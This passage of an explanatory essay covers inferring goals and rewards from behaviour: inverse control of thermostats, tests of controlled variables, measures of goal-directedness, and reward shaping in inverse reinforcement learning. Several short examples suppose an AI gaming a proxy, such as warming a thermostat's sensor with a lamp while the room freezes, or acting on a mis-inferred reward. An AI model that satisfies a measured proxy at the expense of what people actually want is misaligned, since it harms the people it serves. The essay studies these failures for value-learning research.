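The extra part, ½x₁² + x₁x₂, equals half the square of the next running total minus half the square of the present one. When these differences are added over many steps, all the terms cancel except those for the first and last totals. If the running total starts at 4 and ends at 0, the extra part adds up to −8 whatever the thermostat does in between, so it cannot influence the choice of rule. Any number between 0 and 1 would work in place of the factor of one half. General decision problems also have ambiguities of this kind.

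A controller with one control and n measured variables has n gains, but the cost on those variables has n(n + 1)/2 weights. The simple thermostat has one gain and one weight, this one has two gains and three weights, and a controller with ten variables has ten gains and 55 weights. Jin and colleagues prove that the weights cannot be uniquely recovered when the unknown weights outnumber the gains and the rule has no constant offset. An observer who knows in advance that some weights are zero may still be able to recover the rest.

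An inferred cost function can be useful even if other cost functions would explain the same behavior. Zhang and Ringh construct an estimator whose gains converge to the true gains as the data grow, although its cost function may not converge to the true one. Jin and colleagues tested whether such a cost function still predicts a controller's actions when its planning horizon changes. They simulated a controller with two state variables that planned ten steps ahead, recorded eight of its actions, and inferred the three weights of its cost function. Because the actions revealed only two gains, the inferred weights differed from the true ones. They then used the inferred weights to predict the controller's actions in 1,000 new states with the horizon shortened to four steps and to two. The average errors were 0.16 for four steps and 0.38 for two, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for a method that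 copied the original control rule.

They also tried a method that assumed the wrong planner, treating the eight actions as parts of one long plan. Its errors were 0.33 and 0.79. When the researchers added 5% noise to the recorded actions, the two methods had similar errors, 0.14 and 0.35 for the correct planner and 0.18 and 0.34 for the wrong one. This is only one small simulation, but it suggests that even slight noise in the data can make a mistake about the planner hard to detect.

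A deadline can remove the ambiguity between costs. If nothing counts after a certain hour for the simple thermostat with q = 0.5, heat added late affects fewer of the steps that count, so the gains over the last four steps are about 0.49, 0.45, 0.33 and 0. Each gain constrains the cost separately, whereas a thermostat that runs indefinitely gives the same constraint at every step. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a changing rule of this kind determines all the weights, including the weight on the final state.

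### The room or the sensor

The calculations also depended on the observer knowing which variable to put in the cost. A thermostat responds to the temperature of its sensor, but x could stand for either the sensor's temperature or the room's. Since the two normally agree, an observer cannot tell from a record of ordinary days which one the mechanism stabilises.

William Powers proposed the *test of the controlled variable* as a way to find out what a system is controlling. The test is part of *perceptual control theory*, which holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions near certain reference values, much as a thermostat does. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the test as disturbing what the system perceives and observing which actions follow.

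1. Choose a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Disturb it, and work out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Measure how far it actually moves.
4. If it moves much less than expected, check that the system's own actions are the cause, and that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.
5. Repeat with rival variables, using disturbances that affect one but not the other.

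In the simple thermostat example, opening the window removes one degree per step, so an unheated room would be ten degrees colder after ten steps. The actual room is only two degrees colder because the heater makes up the difference. Room temperature therefore passes the test so far. A test that required complete cancellation would have rejected it, because this thermostat always leaves part of the change uncorrected.

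The sensor's temperature passes the same test, so the tester needs a disturbance that separates it from the room's temperature. With the window still open and the room at 18 degrees, the tester places a small lamp beside the sensor, warming the sensor by two degrees but not the rest of the room. The sensor now reads 20 and the heating stops. As the room cools, the reading falls to 19, 18.5, 18.25 and finally 18, when the room is at 16. The thermostat has cancelled the lamp's effect on the sensor by letting the room cool by two degrees.

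The tester can confirm this by shutting the sensor in a box kept at 18 degrees and opening a second window. The heater keeps adding one unit per step without correcting for the second window, so the room gets one degree colder at every step. The thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only while the two change together.

The thermostat's designer presumably cared about the people in the room. An AI system that tried to satisfy the controlled variable could warm the sensor with a lamp and let the room freeze, much like Drake's proposal to stimulate a mouse's brain. The test can still help if the tester applies it to the household instead of the thermostat. If someone feels cold, finds the lamp and moves it, that is evidence that they care about the temperature of the room and not of the sensor.

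The test compares only the candidates that somebody has thought of. If the tester adds a small voltage to the wire from the sensor, the electrical signal returns to its old value and the sensor's temperature shifts, so the signal is a better candidate than the sensor's temperature. Candidates are harder to list for people. Powers published studies in 1978 in which people used a joystick to hold a cursor in position. In a similar task, someone who keeps a cursor level with a moving target might be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line that joins them. The experimenter can distinguish the two by moving the cursor and target further apart sideways, because the same vertical distance then makes a smaller angle.

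### Overriding the thermostat

Records of a good controller's behavior are hard to interpret. The thermostat that adds up its errors holds the room close to 20 degrees while its heating rises and falls with the weather. An observer would find that the heating correlates strongly with the weather and hardly at all with the room temperature, even though the thermostat senses the temperature and not the weather. The Psychologist lists the lack of a reliable relation between input and output as a prediction of Powers's theory.

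An observer who sees only temperatures may not even be able to tell that there is a heater. Suppose every deviation halves at each step. The simple thermostat with a gain of 0.5 does this in a room that keeps its heat, but so does a leaky room without a heater on a day when it is 20 degrees outside. With b = r = 1, these combinations all produce the same record:

| Share of a deviation that persists without heating (a) | Gain (k) | Inferred weight on discomfort (q) |
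|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, prove the general result for controllers that run indefinitely. They are interested in neuroscience, where researchers record brain activity without knowing how the system would behave without control. They suggest measuring the control signal as well. For the thermostat, this means adding a heat meter, which would rule out the room without a heater and show that the gain is 0.5.

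Even with a heat meter, the observer cannot determine q from the readings alone, because heat and temperature always move together under a fixed rule. The same readings fit a room with a = 1 and b = 1, where q is 0.5, and a room with a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, where q is 1.25, equally well. The observer can tell the two rooms apart by overriding the thermostat. Switching the heater off for one step reveals a, and adding one unit of heat by hand reveals b.

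Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026) show in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* that a deadline can make the gain vary without anyone intervening. When the gain is 0.45, the deviation shrinks to 0.55 of its size, and when the gain is 0.33, it shrinks to 0.67. Together, these results imply that a and b are both 1. The method needs the gain to vary enough, and Yu and colleagues derive a number that measures this variation. As that number approaches zero, small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. A household thermostat with a constant gain has no variation, so the observer would have to create some.

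These methods measure how the room actually works, but the designer acted on what they believed about it. An observer who measures b = 1 and assumes the designer knew this will infer q = 0.5, which is wrong for the designer who believed b was 0.5. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) infers an agent's reward and its beliefs about the dynamics together, and recovered both for a simulated agent whose settings the researchers knew. Inferring both requires richer behaviour than a single constant gain. A deadline would again be enough, since in the second-to-last step the designer who believes b is 1 uses a gain of 0.33 and the one who believes it is 0.5 uses 0.15.

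The observer could also intervene on the designer's belief by showing them how strong the heater really is. A designer who already had the right figure will leave the gain at 0.5, while the one who thought the heater was half as strong will lower it to about 0.43. An AI system that had inferred q = 0.5 from the thermostat alone would keep the gain at 0.5 in both cases and give the second designer more heating than they wanted.

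## Telling a system with goals from one without

A method that finds preferences in everything would pass every test on systems that have them. Many inference methods come close to this because they choose the best fit from a list of reward functions, and one can always be found. If the agent in the five-cell corridor flips a coin at every step, its first two steps go in the same direction half the time. In those runs, the two-candidate method assigns 96% probability to a goal the agent doesn't have.

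Testers therefore need negative controls, which are systems without goals, and the method must be able to return "none". In the corridor, the tester can add a third candidate, an aimless walker that goes left or right with equal probability, and start with a third of the probability on each candidate. Two steps to the right then put 73% of the probability on cell 5 and 25% on the aimless walker. A step right followed by a step back puts 51% on the aimless walker. Two steps are too few to establish whether the system has a goal, but a longer record could.

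Controls also show how much evidence a positive result provides. If a method reports a goal in 95% of the systems that have one and in 30% of the controls, its report multiplies the odds of a goal by 95/30, or about three. If it reports a goal in every system, its report leaves the odds unchanged. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that claims of deliberate scheming by AI systems are similarly hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

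### The stone, the thermostat and the game-playing computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the laws of physics and the thing's construction. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. Dennett considers the intentional stance justified when it helps to predict behaviour.

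Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss examples including a falling stone and a thermostat. The stone follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that curve, whereas Newton's laws give the whole path without referring to a goal. The thermostat is borderline because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

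Dennett's third example is a game-playing computer, such as a chess program. Orseau and colleagues illustrate it with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

People may take the intentional stance toward a system that does no planning, such as the Go network, which only reacts to the current board. This complicates the choice of negative controls. For example, a programmer could store the best step for every cell of the corridor in a table. The table would do no planning, but it would produce the same steps as a perfect planner, so a method that uses only behaviour as evidence would almost certainly ascribe a goal to it. A fair control for such a method must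 differ from a goal-seeker in its behaviour as well as in how it is built.

### A contest between two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues treat the two stances as rival hypotheses and compare them using Bayes' rule. Their test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses the triangle's path, then uses the method to infer whether the triangle is better described as a *device* or an *agent*.

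A device responds to what is directly in front of it and to its last move. There are six kinds of cell (wall, empty and four colours) and four possible last moves, so a device can meet 24 situations, and there are more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules for responding to them. The *mixture over devices* averages the predictions of all such rules, including unreliable ones. If the triangle has met a situation N times and made a certain move n of those times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4) the next time. A move therefore starts at 1/4 and rises to 2/5 and then 3/6 as the triangle repeats it in that situation.

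An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best step towards that balloon with some probability, called its reliability, and a worse step otherwise. The *mixture over goals* averages over the four balloons and every level of reliability. If a path has 20 steps and each is the only best step towards the same balloon, the path has a probability of 1/21 under the hypothesis that the triangle wants that balloon. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would give the path a probability of about one in a trillion.

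The method starts with even odds between the two mixtures. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the devices and the goals give to the observed path, then

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues report each probability as a log loss, where lower is better:

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
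| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the odds are 944 to 1 in favour of an agent, a probability of 99.9%. For the random moves, the difference is 2.47. Since e^2.47 is about 11.8, the odds are 11.8 to 1 in favour of a device, a probability of 92%.

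A short calculation roughly reproduces the circling result. A triangle that circles four empty cells for 24 steps meets four situations six times each and always makes the same move in each. The device mixture gives each set of six moves a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84, and four times the natural logarithm of 84 is 17.7, close to the published 18.01 for 25 steps. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent's path, because a triangle that only reacted to the cell ahead would rarely reach a balloon in such a difficult place.

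### How the verdict depends on the candidates

Both descriptions fit the random moves badly, so the 92% is less of a success on a negative control than it appears. Giving each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either mixture. The device mixture includes a perfectly random mover, but it spreads its probability over many habits that this triangle does not have. If plain guessing had been a third candidate with equal prior odds, it would have been favored over the devices by about 20 to 1.

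Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple rule, to turn when a wall is in front, explains the wall-follower's path without a purpose, though they concede that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". They may be right, but the four candidate goals were all balloons, so the test did not compare the rule with a goal of avoiding walls.

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device score is 64.5. An agent with one fixed goal scores 92.1, because half the journey makes no sense whichever balloon is the goal, and the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agent's score drops to 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

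The path is the same in both cases. The first verdict was wrong because of misspecification, meaning that the assumed agent differed from the one that produced the data, and the enormous odds in the verdict's favor did not reveal the error. A method that assumes too narrow a range of agents can therefore pass its negative controls and still classify a person who changes their mind as a mechanism.

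The list of devices matters as much as the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues consider letting the devices include every possible computer program, with shorter programs more probable. One of those programs is an interpreter, which takes a goal and computes the best actions for it. Any agent can then also be described as a device whose program is longer by the length of the interpreter, so no amount of behaviour can favour the agent by more than a fixed amount set by that length. Penalising programs for the time they take removes this limit, but if the penalty applies to the devices' computation and not to the agents' planning, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest also penalising complicated goals. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

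### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study what happens when an observer may choose both the goal and the beliefs to attribute to a system. They take an *as-if* approach, asking whether the system behaves as though it were an agent and leaving open whether it truly is one. This approach can describe a thermostat without settling whether it is an agent, which writers on agency have long disputed.

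The observer imagines an environment that the system might believe it is in, with a signal for success that the system cannot see. McGregor and colleagues call this a *teleo-environment*. It represents both the system's supposed beliefs and its supposed goal, and it need not resemble the real surroundings. The observer may ascribe it to the system if the system's behaviour would maximise the chance of succeeding in it at least once.

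They prove that every deterministic behaviour is the unique best behaviour in some teleo-environment. The proof uses an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it departs from its actual behaviour. For example, an observer can say that the triangle runs in circles because it believes one step out of the circle would make success impossible forever. Random behaviour is never uniquely best in this framework, unless limits such as a poor memory restrict what the system can do. But an observer can still ascribe a trivial goal to it, such as one it achieves no matter what it does.

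McGregor and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge for *Agents and Devices*. If every deterministic system is optimal for something, optimal behaviour cannot distinguish agents from other systems. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiment by fixing the environment and allowing only four goals. A method that allows more goals could penalise complexity instead. Describing the circling triangle's imagined environment takes at least as long as describing the circle, so ascribing the belief does not shorten the description, whereas "it wants the magenta balloon" replaces a long list of moves. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank ascriptions like these, and suspect that the answer lies in the limits of real agents' thinking.

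The framework also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once and can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has succeeded and that action A would bring another success, and a 10% chance that it has not and needs action B. It should choose B, because a second success adds nothing. An observer who thinks the system wants as many successes as possible would wrongly conclude from this choice that the system believes it probably hasn't succeeded yet.

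### Beliefs and preferences for a steam governor

The Watt governor regulates the speed of a steam engine with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls spin faster and swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of regulation without any inner representation of the world. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) recounts William Bechtel's reply that the arm angle stands for the engine's speed, because the valve uses it as an indicator.

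Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show how far an observer can take this kind of description. They use *active inference*, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. In their account the governor senses the angle ψ of its arms, believes that the angle tends to return to a value ψ₀, and acts to make this true. The preferred angle is therefore ψ₀. With suitable assumptions, the action of this imaginary agent follows the equation

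rate of action = −sin(ψ₀) (k/I) (ψ − ψ₀),

where I measures how hard it is to change the speed of the flywheel and k relates the arms' position to the engine's torque. This is the standard engineering equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

To get this match, Baltieri and colleagues assume that the governor's belief settles at ψ₀ almost at once, and they choose its sensory uncertainty to make the constants agree. That uncertainty is proportional to I, so the model assigns more of it to a governor on a heavier flywheel, even if its arms are the same. They also point out that an observer could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

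The preferred angle has a similar weakness. At equilibrium its cosine equals G/k, where G is the load on the engine. If the load is half of k, the arms rest at 60 degrees from the vertical. If the factory then adds machines and the load rises to 0.6k, the arms rest at 53 degrees and the engine runs about 9% slower. The ascribed preference therefore changes with the load. Taking a thermostat's resting temperature for its goal would be the same mistake.

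Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the beliefs belong to the observer, and that looking for them inside the governor would be a category mistake, like supposing an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. They accept that descriptions in terms of beliefs can be useful mathematical tools, but think a theory that fits almost any system may explain little about cognition.

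*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses, though the beliefs may be trivial. Successful regulation is therefore not enough to distinguish systems with goals from the controls.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

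A yes-or-no verdict is a crude result for a borderline case like the thermostat. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number instead, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The predictions come from the same Boltzmann formula that many inverse reinforcement learning methods use. For one decision among n options,

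MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log P_β(choice) − log(1/n)],

where P_β is the probability under the Boltzmann formula for that goal and the average runs over the system's actual choices. The maximum over β means that a system can score well without being perfect, and that doubling every reward leaves the score unchanged.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With rewards of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction uses β = 0.69, which gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess the average is log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest value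 possible for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Any system scores 0 for a goal it cannot influence.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and mention that a minus sign would distinguish the two mice. The sign matters a great deal for value learning, since an AI system that gave cheese to the second mouse would be doing the opposite of what the mouse wants.

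A useful control is a clockwork mouse that always turns left. It reaches the cheese half the time, so its MEG for cheese is correctly 0. But if the observer measures where the mouse ends up instead of whether it gets the cheese, "being on the left" predicts every move and the mouse scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends on which variable is measured. Every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. A low score may mean only that the observer has not thought of the right variable.

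They also ran MEG on simulated agents in a grid of 4 by 10 cells with a cliff along one edge. As they made the agents choose more randomly, the scores fell towards 0, both for the true reward and when the algorithm searched for a reward. In a second experiment, they used agents that acted optimally and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares and a reward covering only those squares predicted their behaviour better. An observer who took that reward to be the agents' goal would have concluded that they cared only about the squares they happened to reach.

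### Missing cheese and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. In one case, the mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Every policy is equally good there, so a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering get the same score. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse scores 0 depends on whether the modeller counts the two routes as different outcomes.

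MEG gives 0 in the empty maze. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and under that interpretation the score is correct, because the maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse's goal is cheese. But a score of 0 can't establish that a system has no goal. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese, a tester would put it in a maze with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a partial remedy for systems that lack the ability to reach a goal, which is to measure their abilities first and compare their behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

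Their objection about computation is harder to avoid. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time. If they compete for it, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, and MEG requires one without loops. Game theory offers ways to break the problem into smaller games, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer who already knew the second mouse's habits could treat it as part of the environment and score the first mouse as before, but this doesn't work when both are adapting to each other, as people do.

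Rajcic and Søgaard also ask which goal the measure is supposed to find. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want this now or be content to have it later. The same run through the maze is consistent with all of these goals.

Looking inside the system does not obviously help either. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that different goals leave no distinctive trace in the weights, although they acknowledge that the second program may have been the wrong kind. The result is weak evidence about other ways of looking inside. The earlier work they criticise read a network's internal activity while it was running, which is a different task from reading raw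 weights.

### Whether there is a fact to find

These difficulties suggest there may be no fact about whether a system has goals, only better and worse descriptions of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends a version of this view. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper argues that these decisions are arbitrary and that whether something is an agent depends on them.

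*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This may be an unwelcome consequence, but it doesn't show that the view is false. It may also be less serious than it sounds. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but two observers who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two observers who accept the same devices and the same four balloons will both get 18.16 and 11.31 for the straight path.

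*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies Dennett's criterion in the opposite direction, arguing that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. The beliefs ascribed to the steam governor are consistent with its behaviour, but they only reproduce the engineer's equation and add no predictions, so "useful" has to mean more than "consistent with the behaviour".

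Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, offer a stricter criterion. They distinguish between a system that *is* a model of its environment, as an outside observer can say of a governor, and one that *has* a model. The claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. They add that the difference is a matter of degree.

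The same criterion works for goals. Suppose one walker in the corridor wants cell 5 and another is a toy that always steps right. Both start in cell 3 and leave identical records. If the experimenter extends the corridor to seven cells and starts them both in cell 7, the first walks left to cell 5 while the toy pushes against the end wall. An observer could say that the toy wants to be as far right as possible. This is a new prediction, which the experimenter can test by opening a side passage that leads further right but begins with a step to the left. If the observer instead says that the toy wants to make exactly the moves it makes, no such test can prove the claim wrong, because the observer waits to see each move before naming the goal.

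Whether a system will take the side passage does not depend on who is watching, so a description that predicts this correctly has got something right about the system. The view that there are only better or worse descriptions misses this, but it is more convincing about which goal to name. An experimenter can offer the mouse a grape to separate cheese from food in general, or delay the meal to separate food now from food later, but each answer leaves finer distinctions that nobody has tested. A value-learning method can pass its negative controls without drawing all of these distinctions, but it will still need to draw the ones that affect what an AI system would do for the mouse.

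## Recovering a known reward from simulated agents

A method that passes its negative controls must still find the right goal in a system that has one. A *recovery test* checks this on simulated agents whose settings the experimenter chose, like the agent in the corridor. Psychologists use such tests on their models of human choice, and IRL researchers use them on their algorithms.

### Two slot machines

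Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use the example of a player who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. One machine pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%, and the player doesn't know this at the start. In one of their models, the player keeps an estimate Q of what each machine pays and corrects it after each play:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

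where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The *learning rate* α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far a single result moves the estimate. The player then chooses between the machines by the Boltzmann formula, with reliability β.

An observer who sees only the choices and the payouts has to find both α and β, whose effects can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the player's estimates for both machines start at 0 and the player wins on the first play. A player with α = 0.2 and β = 5 then has a 73% chance of choosing the same machine again, and so does a player with α = 0.5 and β = 2, because only the product of α and β matters at that point. After a second win, the chances are 86% for the first player and 82% for the second, and after a long run of wins they are 99% and 88%. In a short experiment, the observer could therefore confuse a slow learner who chooses reliably with a fast learner who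 chooses erratically.

A recovery test shows in advance how many plays the experiment needs. Wilson and Collins advise researchers to simulate their models across the range of possible settings, and warn that a task is often not rich enough to reveal what the researcher wants to measure. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* starts from the settings that best fit real participants, simulates behaviour with them, and fits the model again. This concentrates the test on settings that people appear to have, but covers a narrower range than random settings would.

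Recovery can fail because the data are noisy or because the model is ambiguous. To find out which, *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (2026) repeated its test without noise. With noisy data, the researchers had recovered the average value that simulated people gave to a group of items quite well, but the variation between items too poorly to use. Without noise, they recovered the averages even better, but recovery of the variation was still only modest. They concluded that the model had more settings than the choices could determine, which more data would not fix.

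### What perfect data leave open

In a recovery test for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the experimenter chooses the simulated agent's reward function. In 2000, Ng and Russell used a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 in one corner. Even an observer who knows the full policy and layout cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere by assuming only that the policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that are zero in most places and under which any departure from the policy would greatly reduce the agent's total reward. That preference would poorly suit an agent whose true reward has many small values.

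Assuming Boltzmann choice rules out the all-zero reward, since an agent with no rewards would choose at random. But it does not rule out *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never affects which policies are best. As Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, the extra terms cancel over a stretch of h steps except at its ends, leaving γʰ times the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The thermostat that added up its errors had an ambiguity of the same kind.

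Take a house with a bedroom, a hall and a kitchen. In the bedroom the agent can stay or go through the door to the hall. In the hall it can go back or enter the kitchen, which ends the walk. The experimenter plants a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen and sets γ = 0.9. If Φ is 1 for the hall and 0 for the other rooms, the two reward functions are:

| Move | Planted reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
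| Stay in the bedroom | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom to hall | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hall to bedroom | 0 | −1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards lead to the same behaviour, even though the shaped reward seems to describe an agent that likes the hall and has no interest in the kitchen. Under the planted reward, an agent in the hall gets 1 by entering the kitchen now and 0.81 by going back to the bedroom first. Under the shaped reward, it gets 0 by entering now and −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19 by going back first. The difference is 0.19 in both cases. In the bedroom, the difference between the agent's options is also the same under both rewards, so even a Boltzmann agent makes the same mistakes equally often, and no record from this house, however long, could show which reward the experimenter planted.

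Shaping can make up a large part of what an algorithm learns. AIRL, a widely used IRL algorithm, learns a reward and a shaping term together. When Kim and colleagues applied it to people crossing a simulated road, the variance of the shaping term was 41% of the variance of the whole learned signal for the median person.

The same ambiguity appears in a recent method for robots. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first learn how Q changes when the robot's action changes slightly, inferring this from how an expert's actions cluster. Q can still shift by any amount in each state, which has the same effect on the reward as a potential, so a separate stage chooses the shift. Chen and colleagues report that their method recovers rewards as well as or better than existing methods and trains two to three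 times faster in most settings. However, demonstrations from one environment do not determine the shift, so how well the method recovers the reward depends partly on the rule for choosing it.

### Moving the agent to a second house

Shaping causes trouble only when the house changes, because many methods store a reward by state and action alone. The shaped reward for using the bedroom door then stays at 0.9 even if the door leads somewhere else.

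Suppose the bedroom door in a second house doesn't open from the inside, and the agent starts in the hall. Under the planted reward, it should enter the kitchen for a reward of 1. An AI that plans with the shaped reward would go back to the bedroom and push at the door forever. It would expect a reward of 0.9 for every push, which adds up to 9 after discounting. The plan would therefore be worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, compared with 0 for entering the kitchen.

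The second house also provides the missing evidence, because an agent with the planted reward usually enters the kitchen there, which an agent with the shaped reward would not usually do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the general result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who knows an agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments with the same reward can determine that reward up to an added constant. Knowing the agent's policies under two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough.

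The first house shows how changing the discount factor helps. With β = 4 and γ = 0.9, an agent in the hall enters the kitchen 68% of the time under both rewards. If the experimenter makes the agent less patient by lowering γ to 0.5, the rate rises to 95% under the planted reward and 90% under the shaped reward. The observer can then tell the two rewards apart by counting how often the agent turns back.

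The added constant remains because, in an environment where walks never end, an extra 1 on every step is worth the same whatever the agent does. In this house, even the constant affects behavior, because entering the kitchen ends the walk and a bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to delay entering.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must choose with Boltzmann-type noise of a known level and account for that noise when planning. The observer must know both layouts, both discount factors and the exact probability of every action. The environments must also differ in a way that affects the ambiguity, so a cosmetic change such as repainting the kitchen would not help. An experimenter can set the discount factor of a simulated agent but not of a person, so with people it is more practical to change their surroundings.

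Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. They have in mind cases such as a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled person for every demonstration. Their learner first observes the expert in each available environment. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment where a demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

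To measure this, the learner calculates how much the best policy in an environment would change if the reward changed slightly. In the first house, replacing the planted reward with the shaped one does not change the best policy, so more demonstrations there would not help the learner distinguish the two rewards. A demonstration in the second house is informative because the best policy does change there.

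Villin and colleagues prove that, after enough initial demonstrations, the error falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments are available. They report that their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. In environments outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations are added. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and that the expert is optimal apart from noise of a known level. If the expert is worse than that, the error increases in proportion to how much worse, and this increase could be large when the expert is a person.

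### Separating what drivers want from what they expect

A driver's beliefs can be mistaken for preferences, as the thermostat designer's were. A driver who never takes a certain route may dislike it or may expect it to be slow.

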